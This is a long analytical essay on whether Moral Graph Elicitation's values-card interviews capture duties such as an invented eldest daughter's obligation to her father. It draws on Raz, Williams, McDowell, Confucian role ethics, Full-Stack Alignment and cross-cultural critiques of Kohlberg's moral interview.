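| Line 3 | A SENSE OF CALM that comes from choosing family | CARE that she has to give, whatever else she would like to do |

Every line of the "Loving Presence" card is based on something Irene said, unlike the feelings of loyalty and blessing on the "Religious Adherence" card. Irene would probably approve "Loving Presence". But it leaves out why the care is her responsibility, which is the basis of her duty, so a nurse who had grown fond of Irene's father could have the same card.

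The scope has changed too. Irene thinks the duty binds eldest children in families like hers, while "Loving Presence" could apply to anyone with a parent who needs them, without binding any of them. The card still includes her father, but as someone she watches over rather than someone with a claim on her. A sense of calm has also replaced the duty's force, so the card would have given her no reason to stay if staying had made her miserable.

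"Care Owed to a Father" keeps all four parts, but someone could follow it exactly and never notice that the old man is frightened. "Loving Presence" doesn't have this fault. Irene does notice his fear and would want that on her card, so the best card for her would probably combine the two.

The difference matters once a chatbot uses the cards. Klingefjord and colleagues show how this could work in a conversation where one of them plays a parent whose son doesn't want to take his Ritalin. At each step, GPT-4 sums up the situation in a short phrase and uses it to find a suitable card. It then reasons about which of the card's attentional policies apply and replies accordingly.

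One can apply the same steps by hand to another invented user, who writes: "I've been offered two years in Singapore. My dad had a stroke in March. I'm the oldest, and honestly I dread being in the house with him." Under "Loving Presence", the chatbot would look for closeness and calm but find dread instead. It might suggest that she could be a warmer daughter by phone from Singapore than at home with him. Under "Care Owed to a Father", it would first ask who will look after him if she goes, and whether that person has agreed. She might still go, but only after settling that. Her dread would be something she needs help with, but it wouldn't decide whether she may leave.

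Actual replies might differ less, since they also depend heavily on the language model's own judgment, whatever the card. "Care Owed to a Father" could also do harm if a chatbot applied it to a woman whose father had beaten her. MGE offers some protection, because a card is preferred only in a particular context, and the context could be "when the user says that a parent's care falls to them". Klingefjord and colleagues expect people to develop special values when they become parents or doctors, so they do allow for roles. But the role then helps the software find the right card, whereas for Irene, being the eldest daughter is the reason to stay.

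### A checklist for card writers

People also learn to run these interviews without a chatbot. A training course from the same school of practice also teaches them to look for constitutive attentional policies (those a person regards as part of living well) and gives card writers a checklist. The writer has to confirm that the person lives this way both for its broad benefits and because it is directly part of a good life for them. Clear goals and fears, such as making money or being accepted, don't qualify. The writer must also check that the value "isn't an internalized norm" or a way to meet other people's expectations.

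Irene's duty fails on both counts. She learned from her family that the eldest should care for a parent, and she made the rule her own, which is what "internalized norm" ordinarily means. She is probably also meeting an expectation, since her father may well have counted on her. Yet she fully endorses the duty. She kept to it when everyone who could advise her was telling her to go, and she has had two years to regret it. The checklist makes no exception for a norm that a person has examined and accepted.

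The course's test for broad benefits also suits Irene poorly. Interviewers ask whether the person would still live this way if any single benefit disappeared. Someone with a real value should say yes, because there are so many benefits that they have stopped keeping track. Irene would pass too, but only because she was never counting benefits, and she might well be puzzled if the interviewer then asked her to name some.

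Another item requires every line on a card to be something the person *wants* to attend to. It seems meant mainly to prevent negative lines that begin with words like "ignore", but read literally, it would also exclude anything a person attends to because she has to.

The idea behind this is sensible. People often describe their lives in terms of what they think they ought to be, and an interviewer who accepts that description may never hear what they care about. One technique in the course is to have people imagine the obstacle gone. If someone was afraid to speak up at work, the interviewer asks what she would have focused on if she couldn't lose her job. That is a good question for her, but the equivalent for Irene would be what she would have done if her father hadn't had a stroke. She would have gone to Rotterdam. The interviewer would learn about an ambition she had willingly given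 up, but not why she gave it up.

The course's designers don't claim to cover everything that people call values. In their main essay on the subject, they set aside ideas about what a family should be like and how a father should behave, which they describe as related to the values they teach people to find, but not quite the same. Ideas about how a daughter should behave presumably fall into the same category.

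It is unclear how much of the checklist was used in the 2023 trial. Klingefjord and colleagues keep the chatbot's prompts in a public repository rather than in the paper. But the chatbot's instruction to look for an underlying good rests on much the same view of rules.

### Looking behind a rule

The Meaning Alignment Institute relies on that view when, in the abortion scenario, it replaces sending the girl to her religious leader with giving her wise mentors. Klingefjord and colleagues do something similar when they pair the rule "Follow the word of the religious leader" with two questions a chatbot could ask itself, both taken from real participants. One is whether it can help the person find people in their life with more wisdom and experience. The other is whether it can help them see their life through the eyes of someone older.

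Spelled out, the argument for making this kind of replacement seems to go like this:

1. A rule tells people what to do and leaves out the reason.
2. Anyone who holds a rule does so because it serves some further good, or because other people have pressed it on them.
3. If the rule serves a further good, an interviewer can describe that good in words that people who reject the rule could accept.
4. If the rule comes only from outside pressure, it isn't the person's own value, and a model shouldn't learn it.
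5. So a model loses nothing it should have learned when the interviewer replaces the rule with whatever lies behind it.

The institute never makes the claim this strongly. It says that religious rules "often" protect underlying values, and it allows for exceptions in a footnote. Klingefjord and colleagues also qualify their claim that one can separate an ideological stance from the values that led someone to adopt it, adding "if they exist". But the chatbot's question about the underlying good depends on something close to the strong version.

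The first premise is true of many rules, and the religious leader is a fair example. One could quibble that "ask your pastor, because God put him in charge of you" is a rule that includes its reason.

To test the third premise, suppose the girl has an atheist great-aunt who is wiser than her pastor. A participant who wanted the girl to have wise mentors will be happy with the great-aunt. A participant who thinks the pastor has authority over his congregation will say that nobody else can stand in for him, however good their advice is. A Catholic will also see a practical difference, since only a priest can absolve the girl. "Wise mentors" is therefore a good translation of the rule for only some of the people who state it. The chatbot could ask about the great-aunt to find out whether it fits a particular participant.

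The argument depends mostly on the second premise. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman and colleagues offer a similar pair of explanations for someone who puts career before relationships. They say the choice could reflect internal ambition or external social pressure, and that a ranking of the person's preferences wouldn't show which. Irene made the opposite choice, and neither half of the premise fits her. The obvious further good is that her father gets looked after, but the nurse would have secured that. Social pressure doesn't explain her choice either, because her brothers and friends were all pushing her towards Rotterdam.

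A defender could point out that the pressure probably came earlier, when Irene was growing up. But how someone acquired a commitment doesn't settle whether it is theirs now. Irene's parents also taught her to tell the truth, and nobody would tell her that honesty isn't really her value because she learned it at home.

The defender could instead count keeping faith with her father as a further good, and say that Irene stayed for that. She might agree. But this good is her duty under another description, so a card that recorded it would have to mention her father's claim on her. An interviewer who then replaced it with something more general, such as closeness to family, would leave out the duty that made the premise true. So the second premise is false of Irene on a narrow reading of "further good", and on a wide reading it is true but no longer supports the conclusion.

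The Meaning Alignment Institute applies the same reasoning to the World Values Survey, which asks people whether they agree with statements such as "We depend too much on science and not enough on faith." The institute thinks there might be much more agreement if the survey asked what ways of living science and faith make possible. That seems likely for some respondents, but others would answer that they owe faith to God whatever way of living it makes possible, and the disagreement would remain.

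### When a duty settles the matter

Irene told the chatbot there wasn't much to choose. Several philosophers have given reasons to take an answer like hers at face value, even though it might sound evasive.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz distinguished two kinds of reasons in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975). A first-order reason counts for or against doing something. A second-order reason is a reason to act, or not to act, on some other reason. Raz called a reason not to act on another reason an exclusionary reason. In his example, Colin promises his wife that he will base decisions about their son's education only on the boy's interests. Saving money is still a reason for Colin to choose a cheap school, but because of his promise he shouldn't act on it.

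On Raz's account, a duty combines a reason to do something with a reason not to be moved by certain considerations against it. In *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, Heuer (2023) credits the account with explaining why obligations seem to restrict our freedom. She quotes Ezequiel Monti's point that Raz can explain how strict a duty is without saying anything about its weight. So Irene doesn't have to show that her father's care was worth more than a Dutch engineer's salary. The salary was a reason to go, perhaps an excellent one, but she thinks she shouldn't have decided on that basis.

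This can mislead an interviewer who asks about attention. Raz's exclusionary reasons restrict what a person acts on but leave her free to think about the rest. Irene may have lain awake thinking about Rotterdam every night for a month. If the chatbot asks what she attended to, she could truthfully talk about the job, the money and her disappointment. She might hardly mention that he is her father, because she never had to think about it. An attentional policy has to be a *criterion*, which should rule out the salary, but participants answer the question without hearing that definition.

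Some philosophers doubt that exclusionary reasons exist or work as Raz thought. Noam Gur accepts the concept but denies that it is reasonable to exclude valid reasons completely. Emran Mian and Stephen Perry argue that Raz's examples are first-order reasons. If they are right, Irene's duty is a very strong reason to be weighed against her other reasons, and she could list it on a card beside her other criteria. The chatbot would still need to ask a question that brought it up.

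Raz's own examples tend to involve promises and authority. In *The most compelling instances of exclusionary reasons*, Faggion argues that Raz neglected considerations that are excluded by their nature, and that these help to explain affective relationships. An inheritance might be such a consideration. If Irene had stayed because her father's house was worth more than the salary in Rotterdam, most people would feel that something had gone wrong, even though she did the right thing.

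The English philosopher Bernard Williams made a related point about justification in his essay "Persons, Character and Morality". He considers a man who can rescue only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Some philosophers would want the man to reason that she is his wife *and* that it is permissible in such situations to save one's wife. Williams replied that this gives the man "one thought too many", and that his wife might reasonably hope the first thought would be enough.

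When the chatbot asks Irene what good lies behind a rule, it is asking for an extra thought of this kind. But Williams's view also raises a problem for the duty card. He was suspicious of moral obligation as philosophers usually understand it, and he might have found an extra thought in "he is my father and the eldest child is required to care for him". On his view, "he's my father" could be the whole reason. An interviewer could therefore also distort Irene's reasoning by pressing her to state her duty in full, with its ground, scope, addressee and force.

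John McDowell, a South African philosopher, goes further than Raz. In essays from the late 1970s, he argues that when a virtuous person sees clearly what a situation requires, the considerations against it are *silenced* rather than outweighed. In that situation they no longer count as reasons at all, whereas Raz's excluded reasons still do. A brave person may know that she could be hurt and not see this as any reason to run away. If Irene is like that, a truthful card might have only one line. A chatbot set up to produce several lines will have to fill the others with details such as the tablets and the frightened nights.

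McDowell also gives MGE some support. He thinks that being good largely means perceiving what is important in each case, and that nobody could write it all down as rules. MGE collects attentional policies for a similar reason. He would sympathize with an interviewer who asked Irene what she saw when she looked at her father. But part of what she saw was that she had to stay, and the interviewer would need to accept that as an answer.

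The Confucian objection concerns the person answering. Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont, who translated the Chinese *Classic of Family Reverence* in 2009, read early Confucian texts as a role ethics. On their reading, people become who they are by living roles such as daughter, sister and neighbour with particular others, rather than being individuals first and taking on the roles later. If that is right, it would be odd to ask Irene what *she* cares about underneath being a daughter, because she would have no separate self to consult.

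However, Ames and Rosemont wouldn't simply prefer "Care Owed to a Father". They contrast role ethics with moral theories built on rules and principles, and they care deeply about the feeling with which people live their roles. In the *Analects*, Confucius complains that people think they are good children because they feed their parents, when they feed their dogs and horses too. Without respect, he asks, what is the difference? A Confucian reader might therefore wish the card included the line about noticing when the father is frightened, and might object to an interviewer who made Irene choose between love and duty. Other scholars think Confucius is better understood as a virtue ethicist, and a Confucian upbringing doesn't commit anyone to Ames and Rosemont's theory of the self.

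### Three replies on behalf of the interview

MGE's defenders can point out that its main philosophical source, Charles Taylor, is not an individualist. In *Sources of the Self* (1989), he argues that one becomes a self only among other selves. People learn the language for describing what matters to them from parents and others they talk with, and they keep defining themselves in relation to those people and a wider community. Taylor's strong evaluation also has room for duties, since Irene could see leaving as base and staying as honourable. Klingefjord and colleagues follow him here by counting the difference between virtuous and vicious options among the things that make a choice meaningful.

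This is a good defence of the theory, and it suggests that individualism isn't built into the idea of a values card, but it is a weaker defence of the interview. Klingefjord and colleagues use Taylor's account of how values guide choices and how people become wiser, but they don't use his account of the self to decide what the chatbot should ask. An interviewer who did might ask Irene who taught her that the care falls to the eldest, and what she thinks she would owe her brothers if one of them fell ill.

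Defenders can also reply that an attentional policy can name another person's claim, as "Care Owed to a Father" does. The training course's theory offers a reason to accept such a card. In that theory, adopting a constitutive policy means judging what is part of a larger whole, such as a good relationship or being a good scientist. Irene could say that looking after her father is part of being his daughter. That seems to be the kind of judgment the theory describes, though an interviewer using the checklist would reject it as an internalized norm. The theory therefore allows more room for duties than the checklist does, and an interviewer could follow the theory.

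The format permits a duty but doesn't make one likely to appear. Irene's clearest statements about her duty were that the care was "still mine to do" and that her aunt considered "whose job it was", and both came after a question about something else. The interview has no strategy for asking whom she owes or what would release her from the duty.

The strongest reply to Irene's supporters is that an unexamined norm may not be the person's own. Families often hand the care of a parent to a daughter because it suits everyone else. Irene's brothers offered to pay for a nurse, but neither offered to give up his job. An interviewer who accepts "it falls to the eldest" without question may help preserve an arrangement that Irene would reject if she thought about it. A chatbot trained on her card might then pass the arrangement on to other women.

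That is a strong reason to ask her about the duty, but not to assume what she will find. Psychologists have found that people can experience a duty as their own, so this norm could still be Irene's own even though it began outside her. The interviewer could ask whether she would still have stayed if the eldest had been a son, or whether she would want her own eldest child to turn down such a job. She might decide that the rule is unfair and that she stayed out of love, or that the rule is right and her brothers owe more than they have given. Both answers would come from reflection, but only the first would make "Loving Presence" the better card.

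### Norms in Full-Stack Alignment

In *Full-Stack Alignment* (December 2025), Edelman and colleagues accept much of the objection. They want AI systems to represent both values (what people care about) and norms (shared rules or expectations that guide behaviour, such as keeping promises). They also want better ways to model shared norms, social roles and "other-regarding commitments", and Irene's duty has elements of all three.

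Several proposed ways for an AI system to handle norms would each preserve different parts of her duty. One uses simulated games in which a system looks for collective behaviour that individual desires don't explain, and treats it as evidence of a norm. If such a system observed a town where eldest children kept turning down jobs they wanted in other towns, it could infer that something requires the eldest to stay. It would then keep the scope of the duty and at least some of its force, but it wouldn't learn from their behaviour why they stay or whom they think they owe this duty to.

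Another proposal is for AI systems to work out which norms people could justify to one another, by simulating a bargain between them or asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way. This would give a reason for the duty, such as that families need a settled way to share care. A system could reach a fair arrangement this way, perhaps fairer than the one Irene's family has. But Irene's own reason was that he is her father, which she knew without imagining a bargain.

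The force of the duty would depend on how the mathematics represents it. In an appendix, Edelman and colleagues describe research in which agents trade off obeying a norm against getting what they want. They also describe norms as constraints that any acceptable plan must satisfy. A trade-off would weigh Irene's duty against the salary, and Raz denied that duties work this way. A constraint would come closer to Irene's own view, because it would rule out from the start any plan that left her father without her care.

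The checklist would exclude Irene's duty as an internalized norm, but the duty might not count as a norm at all. On one account that Edelman and colleagues discuss, a rule is a norm only if the relevant community practises or accepts it, and Irene's brothers and friends seem not to accept hers. Many people who keep their parents' customs after moving to another country are presumably in the same position.

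Edelman and colleagues present MGE, with its interview unchanged, as a worked example of their approach. They report that participants who had wanted a reply like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" paid attention, on reflection, to opportunities to consult "trusted mentors with more life experience" and to ways of connecting the choice to a personal relationship with faith and conscience. The paper argues elsewhere for representing norms in their own right, but its example still recasts the religious rule as attention to mentors and conscience, and does not record the Bible's instruction as a norm that the participant holds.

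*Full-Stack Alignment* therefore answers the objection only in principle so far, because it gives duties a place beside values but doesn't include an interview to elicit them. Edelman and colleagues list as an open question how to turn norms stated in words into structures an AI system can reason about and reliably follow. The statement "I'm the eldest, and his care falls to me" would be a good test case.

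## Kohlberg's moral interview outside the United States

In the 1950s the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg began presenting people with moral dilemmas and grading the reasons they gave. Researchers then took his interview to dozens of countries. Critics said it misread duties, and psychologists argued over the results for decades. Nobody seems to have taken the values-card interview to that many countries, but the dispute gives some idea of what to look for if somebody does.

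### Heinz, Joe and the scoring manual

In Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, a woman is dying of cancer and one drug might save her. The druggist who discovered it charges $2,000 for a small dose, ten times what it costs him. Her husband, Heinz, can borrow only about $1,000, and the druggist won't lower the price or wait for the rest. So Heinz breaks in and steals the drug. The interviewer asks whether he should have done it, and why.

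The reasons a person gives matter much more than whether they answer yes or no. To draw out those reasons, the interviewer has a list of follow-up questions about whether Heinz has a duty to steal the drug, whether it matters if he doesn't love his wife, and whether he should steal it for a stranger or a pet. In another dilemma, a father promises his son Joe that he can go to camp if he earns the money himself. Joe earns it, and then his father changes his mind and asks for the money.

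Afterwards a scorer compares the person's reasons with sample reasons in a long manual. Each sample belongs to one of six stages, and the matches determine the person's score. Sachdeva, Singh and Medin describe the stages in *Culture and the quest for universal principles in moral reasoning* (2011). At the lowest level, people follow rules that others impose, for example to avoid punishment. In the middle, or "conventional", stages, they uphold their society's values and meet the obligations their community places on them. At the top, they recognise ethical principles that hold for all rational people.

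Answers about family roles therefore tended to score in the middle. "A husband has to look after his wife" and "a son gives his father the money" are both conventional reasons. To score higher, a respondent had to support the role with a principle that applies to everyone, such as the value of a human life. Irene, the invented eldest daughter, would probably score in the middle too, because she claims nothing about families unlike her own.

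Kohlberg had a serious reason for ranking principle above obedience, since someone who does whatever the community requires has no defence when it requires something terrible. Crain (1985) relates in *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* that before university Kohlberg served as an engineer on an old freighter that carried refugees from Europe to Israel. It is easy to see how that experience could lead him to this ranking. But he developed the stages from interviews with 72 boys in Chicago, who may have rarely encountered a duty that was neither obedience nor a universal principle.

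Kohlberg's scheme ranks a duty that binds everyone highest, and one that binds only eldest daughters lower. The ideology rating that Klingefjord and colleagues used does almost the opposite, penalising a duty that binds everyone. A person who reasons from a role could score badly on Kohlberg's scheme for being too attached to her position, and also on the ideology rating for insisting too strongly on what others in that position must do.

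### Reasons the manual couldn't place

In 1985 the psychologist John Snarey reviewed 45 studies that had used Kohlberg's interview in 27 cultural groups. Much of what he found supported Kohlberg. People in very different places moved through the lower and middle stages in roughly the expected order and seldom skipped one. But none of the eight traditional tribal or village societies in the review showed any postconventional reasoning, Kohlberg's highest level, according to Sachdeva and colleagues.

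That zero could mean that nobody in those villages reasoned from principle, or that some people did but the manual did not cover their principles. Snarey concluded that the model was culturally biased, because Kohlberg had developed it largely with city people.

The count alone can't settle which reading is right, because villagers would score zero whether they had no principles or the scheme missed all the ones they had. Answers that fitted the manual badly are better evidence. Some Indian respondents appealed to the unity of all life, which joins people with animals and plants. Kohlberg's interviewers gave people a chance to say this by asking about saving a pet, but his account of moral principles didn't include it. In Ladakh, a Tibetan Buddhist region of northern India, monks scored lower than laypeople. Years of training in ethics are unlikely to have made the monks worse at moral reasoning,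 and the researchers who interviewed them concluded that Kohlberg's model couldn't account for principles of cooperation and non-violence.

A study in Taiwan addresses roles most directly. Participants' scores could change depending on whether they reasoned as a son or as a father. Kohlberg's theory does not allow for this, because a stage is supposed to describe how a person thinks, whatever role he takes. People who reason from roles would expect the reasons to change, because a father and a son owe each other different things, and they would not take the change as a sign of less mature thinking.

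Some village leaders in Papua New Guinea blamed the community, because Heinz had asked everyone for help and nobody had given it. In the dilemma, his failed attempts to borrow only explain why he is desperate, and the questions that follow are about Heinz alone. These men thought the neighbours also had a duty to save his wife, and had failed in it before Heinz stole anything.

Communal reasons also appeared outside villages. In *Israeli Moral Development Study, 1969-1978*, Snarey, Reimer and Kohlberg followed adolescents on kibbutzim, partly to test whether the model was valid in another culture. Snarey came to think that the scoring manual handled communal principles poorly, such as the idea that members of a community share responsibility for one another's welfare. Kohlberg deserves credit for taking part in this research. He revised the scoring more than once, and some of the awkward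 findings came from his collaborators.

The same complaint arose inside the United States. The psychologist Carol Gilligan compared the answers of two children, Jake and Amy. Jake was sure that Heinz should steal the drug because life matters most. Amy thought about what the wife's survival meant to the husband, and said she might answer differently in another context. Kohlberg's scheme would at best put her at a conventional stage. Gilligan also thought that Amy and the interviewer had misunderstood each other. The interviewer was asking whether Heinz should act, while Amy assumed he should and was working out how, since stealing seemed a poor way to do it. The interviewer kept repeating the question, and Amy became less confident each time.

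### Babaji and the stolen medicine

Richard Shweder, an anthropologist, and Nancy Much analyzed a single interview in their 1987 essay *Determinations of Meaning*, with a Hindu man in Orissa, in eastern India, whom they call Babaji. The interviewer gave him a local version of the Heinz dilemma, with Heinz renamed Ashok.

Babaji says that Ashok should not steal the medicine, because stealing is a sin and God decides how long people live. He says Ashok could raise the money by selling his land or, if he has none, by selling himself into service for a fixed time. The interviewer reminds him of a saying about jumping into fire for others. Babaji agrees that Hindu *dharma*, the moral order that lays down what each person must do, calls for sacrifice, but he says it doesn't call for theft.

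Babaji doesn't seem to be simply following rules, because he then adds that the scriptures do sometimes permit stealing. If he stole to save the interviewer's life, that could be an act of dharma. But a man can't steal for himself, his children or his wife. When the interviewer objects that Ashok would be stealing for his wife and not for himself, Babaji replies that a man's wife is his own.

Kohlberg's questions start with the wife and then ask about a stranger, on the assumption that a husband has the most obvious reason to steal and that it takes a more principled thinker to extend that reason to people he doesn't know. Babaji, by contrast, can more easily justify the theft for a stranger, because he thinks stealing for one's own family is partly self-interested, however desperate the husband feels. He therefore counts Ashok's closeness to his wife against him in Orissa, although the same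 closeness excuses Heinz in Chicago.

A scorer who compared each of Babaji's sentences with the manual would find references to sin, prison and scripture. Fear of punishment belongs near the bottom of Kohlberg's scheme and respect for a community's rules in the middle, so Babaji seems unlikely to score near the top. Shweder and Much argue that he leaves most of his reasoning unsaid. He takes for granted that a soul passes through many lives and carries its sins with it. Given that belief, a theft that adds some years to the wife's present life could leave even her worse off. They think that, with the missing premises supplied, he has a coherent moral position that differs from Kohlberg's.

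Some of the questions didn't help draw out Babaji's reasoning. At one point the interviewer asks whether Ashok won't face a lot of difficulties if his wife dies, and whether his family won't break up. Babaji says Ashok can marry again. This sounds callous in writing and has little to do with his main argument, but he was answering a question about the husband's convenience.

With Shweder and Much's method, an analyst who fills in what somebody left unsaid may fill in too much, especially if they already suspect that the official scoring is unfair. Kohlberg's manual tied scorers to what the person had said so that two scorers would reach the same result. The "feelings of loyalty and blessing" on the Christian woman's card may be an example of what happens without that restriction. A generous interpretation is safer if the person is still there to say whether it is right.

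One man's interview is also weak evidence about Hindus in general. Shweder took part in a larger study that compared children and adults from Brahman and "Untouchable" families in the temple town of Bhubaneswar with people from Hyde Park, a university neighbourhood of Chicago. One of its aims was to assess the strengths and limits of Kohlberg's theory.

### A fault in asking and a fault in recording

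Critics of Kohlberg often treated two complaints as one. The first is that a question can prompt the wrong kind of answer, so the person never states the reason they would have given unprompted (a *fault in asking*). The second is that the scoring scheme can lack a category for a reason the person does state (a *fault in recording*).

For the Ladakhi monks and the Indians who spoke of the unity of life, the problem seems to be how their answers were recorded in the scores. Their reasons must have been in the transcripts, since people complained that the scores left them out. In Amy's interview, the problem seems to be more in the questioning, because she and the interviewer were discussing different questions. Babaji's interview has some of both problems.

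A researcher can correct a fault in recording years later by writing a better manual and rescoring the old interviews, as Kohlberg's group did with its own data. Correcting a fault in asking requires interviewing people again with different questions, because the old interviews don't contain the missing answers.

In Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE), the first fault would come from the prompt that runs the interview and the second from the prompt that writes the card. The Christian woman's case is hard to classify because the questions had led away from "Thou shalt not kill" before the model left it off the card. If she had repeated the commandment in her last message and the card had still said "religious beliefs", that would clearly be a fault in recording, and a better card-writing prompt might fix it.

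Kohlberg's questions compare rather well with those of a values-card interview. His interviewers asked outright whether Heinz had a duty. They also asked whether it mattered if he loved his wife, which is a good way to tell whether someone is describing an obligation or an affection. If the chatbot asked Irene whether she would have had to stay even if she hadn't been fond of her father, she could say yes, and the transcript would include the duty in her own words. None of MGE's four strategies includes a question like that. Kohlberg's scheme tended to mark down duties like Irene's, but a values-card interview might never elicit them.

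If a duty appears in the answers but not on the card, the recording is at fault. If it appears in neither, the questions may have led the person to leave it out, or the person may not have been thinking of a duty. A single transcript isn't enough to tell which happened, and Kohlberg's critics seldom had a second interview in which the same person was asked different questions.

### What the defenders kept

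Kohlberg's theory held up against these criticisms better than one might expect. In *Implications of Cultural Diversity for the Universality Claims of Kohlberg's Theory*, Boyes and Walker (1988) judged that the available cross-cultural data met the criteria for a strict stage model.

The largest later defence of Kohlberg's theory is *Moral judgment development across cultures* (2007), by John Gibbs, Karen Basinger, Rebecca Grime and Snarey himself. They reviewed 75 studies from 23 countries and found that moral judgment develops in broadly similar ways, and that people in all of these countries hold many of the same basic values. Snarey's name on the paper suggests that he never meant to reject the whole theory. His 1985 review is compatible with the 2007 one, because people everywhere can go through similar early stages even if a manual written in America omits some of the kinds of reasoning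 they later reach.

The 2007 review, however, defends a changed method. Its studies used a questionnaire that Gibbs had developed, which contains no dilemmas. Respondents say how important it is to keep a promise, tell the truth or help their parents, and then explain why. The scoring stops at the fourth stage and drops the postconventional level, where the cross-cultural results had been most embarrassing. Gibbs had theoretical reasons for dropping it, since he thought that reasoning at that level had more to do with philosophical reflection than with ordinary moral growth. Still, the part of Kohlberg's claim that held up covers only the first four stages.

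Both changes are relevant to values cards. The question "How important is it for children to help their parents?" names the duty itself, so it would be a poor way to discover which duties somebody has, and it probably encourages people to agree that the duty matters. But it doesn't turn the duty into a feeling, and the "why" allows a reply such as "because they raised me." In this respect the questionnaire seems safer than the values-card interview.

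However, agreement on stages doesn't answer the complaint about content. Suppose a young woman in Taipei and another in Rotterdam both say children should help their parents, and both score at the third stage. One means she will visit them on Sundays, and the other means she will live with them until they die. The score correctly measures how both women reason, but it is nearly useless for deciding what a chatbot should tell each of them about a job abroad.

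Later work in moral psychology raises a more radical objection. Sachdeva and colleagues describe a shift from studying careful reasoning to studying fast intuitions, with some theorists treating the justifications people offer as more or less irrelevant to how they judge. If those theorists are right, both Kohlberg's manual and a values card record explanations that people construct afterwards. This is probably less serious for values cards, because a chatbot that advises people needs reasons they would stand by, and a reason can be worth following even if it didn't lead to the person's original judgment. But an explanation constructed on the spot is also more likely to be shaped by the question.

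### Duty and choice in the same person

The psychologists Elliot Turiel and Cecilia Wainryb have argued for years against the view of cultural differences that could lead researchers to give Americans one interview and Indians another. In *Moral Development in Culture*, Wainryb objects to sorting whole societies, and sometimes whole continents, into those whose morality is based on rights and those whose morality is based on duties. She argues that people everywhere care about both and give priority to one or the other depending on the situation.

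Much of the evidence comes from children. Wainryb and Recchia, in *Moral Lives Across Cultures*, cite studies in which four- and six-year-olds in Hong Kong distinguished what parents should decide from what was the child's own business. Researchers found similar distinctions among young people in Chile, India, Japan and mainland China. American children defend personal freedom but also recognise family obligations and parental authority, and in many situations they put other people's welfare first.

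Wainryb and Turiel also argue that researchers who call a culture duty-based have usually mistaken some members' views for everyone's, and often the views of those who benefit from the arrangement. Daughters who resent a duty belong to the culture too. An interview designed to bring out duties in India could record what a young woman's elders would like her to say.

That is a good argument against giving people different interviews by nationality, but it doesn't show that the existing interview is safe. If duty and choice are present in everyone, then anyone can lose a duty in the rewording, as the Christian woman did, and she was American. MGE has the advantage of interviewing individuals without assuming what they think based on their country, but that helps only if the questions let them express both concerns.

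Turiel's own theory might also handle some duties poorly. Sachdeva and colleagues explain that he separates moral rules from conventions. Moral rules concern harm, rights and justice, and they hold regardless of what any authority, including God, says. Conventions depend on a particular social system. The commandment in the 2023 transcript concerns harm, so it would count as moral, but not for the reason the woman gave. A duty to fast because God commands it would presumably count as a convention, which isn't how a believer thinks of it.

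### How large the national differences are

Wainryb and Recchia cite a 2002 meta-analysis as confirming that differences between individualistic and collectivistic societies are "neither large nor systematic". But in that meta-analysis, *Rethinking Individualism and Collectivism*, Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier asked whether European Americans are more individualistic and less collectivistic than other people, and answered "a qualified yes".

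They combined 83 studies that used rating scales, 50 of which compared Americans, or in some cases Canadians, with people in other countries. They also examined what the items in 27 such scales asked about. The common core of individualism was valuing personal independence, while that of collectivism was a sense of duty to one's group, which appeared in 85% of the collectivism scales. A typical item is "I would help, within my means, if a relative were in financial difficulty." The collectivism figures therefore roughly indicate how strongly people endorse duties to their group, although most scales also measured other things.

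The table lists differences in units of standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores are spread. Oyserman and colleagues call a difference below 0.4 small and one above 0.7 large.

| Compared with people in | Individualism: Americans higher by | Collectivism: Americans lower by |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 0.77 | 1.06 |
| People's Republic of China | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| India | 0.29 | 0.56 |
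| Hong Kong | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| South Korea | 0.39 | 0.06 (not reliably different from zero) |
| Japan | 0.25 | Americans *higher* by 0.06 |

These numbers don't fit the idea of a single East Asian outlook. Americans scored slightly higher on collectivism than people in Japan, the country psychologists had most often used to represent it. Taiwan's figure is large, though, and so is the 0.96 by which Nigerians exceeded Americans on collectivism. Within the United States, African Americans scored higher than European Americans on individualism and about the same on collectivism. A country's difference from the United States on individualism did not predict its difference on collectivism.

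The Indian difference of 0.56 still leaves a lot of overlap with American scores. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, a randomly chosen American will be more collectivistic than a randomly chosen Indian about a third of the time. For an American and a Nigerian, the figure is about a quarter. An interview that often failed to record duties would therefore misrepresent Nigerians more than Americans on average, but it would still misrepresent many Americans.

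The most useful finding for values cards is that Americans looked fairly collectivistic when a scale asked about enjoying one's group or seeking advice from others, but much less so when it asked about duty. Americans scored 0.41 higher on collectivism than people in Hong Kong in three studies whose scales included a sense of belonging, but 0.34 lower in the nine studies whose scales left it out. Oyserman and colleagues suggest measuring feelings of belonging separately from duty, because Americans can value being close to other people without feeling bound to them.

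A values card called "Loving Presence" contains a similar mixture. If MGE produced cards about closeness to family in both Chicago and Taipei, the institute might conclude that the two groups shared a value, even if they agreed about closeness but differed over what they owed their families. This is an inference from rating scales to a quite different method, but it suggests that any trial abroad should count cards about closeness and cards about obligation separately.

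The meta-analysis acknowledges several weaknesses. More than 80% of its studies used undergraduates, who may be more individualistic than their compatriots. Ratings such as "very important" may not mean the same thing in China as in the United States, since people judge themselves against those around them. Results from the same pair of countries often varied widely. *Using Individualism and Collectivism to Compare Cultures* (Fiske, 2002) argues that this variation challenges the validity of the two concepts, because small changes in the scale or the sample gave such different results. The objection has merit, and it is a reason not to quote a single number for a country. The studies are also more than twenty years old.

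Ratings can't show how people would explain a choice. Someone may tick "strongly agree" beside a duty to relatives but, when explaining a choice to a chatbot, talk about the warmth of family dinners instead. Joan Miller's studies in India and the United States address the separate question of whether people in different countries experience such a duty as their own choice.

### Where the comparison stops

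Kohlberg ranked people's reasoning, whereas a values card is supposed to record what a person cares about without grading it. His manual was meant to score the form of a person's argument, not what the person valued, so two people who disagreed about Heinz could receive the same score. Much of the anger at his method came from the ranking. Concluding that a monk reasons less maturely than his neighbours is worse than missing his principle of non-violence.

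Ranking returns in the moral graph, where other participants, rather than a psychologist with a manual, judge which card is wiser. A village in Papua New Guinea could in theory vote its own principles to the top, but only if the cards still contained them.

The other large difference is that every MGE participant can edit the summary of their reasoning. Kohlberg's respondents didn't see their scores and couldn't contest them. If someone had shown Babaji a summary of his argument, he might have supplied the premises that Shweder and Much had to reconstruct. Evidence that Kohlberg's scorers misplaced an answer therefore isn't evidence that an MGE participant would leave the same mistake uncorrected.

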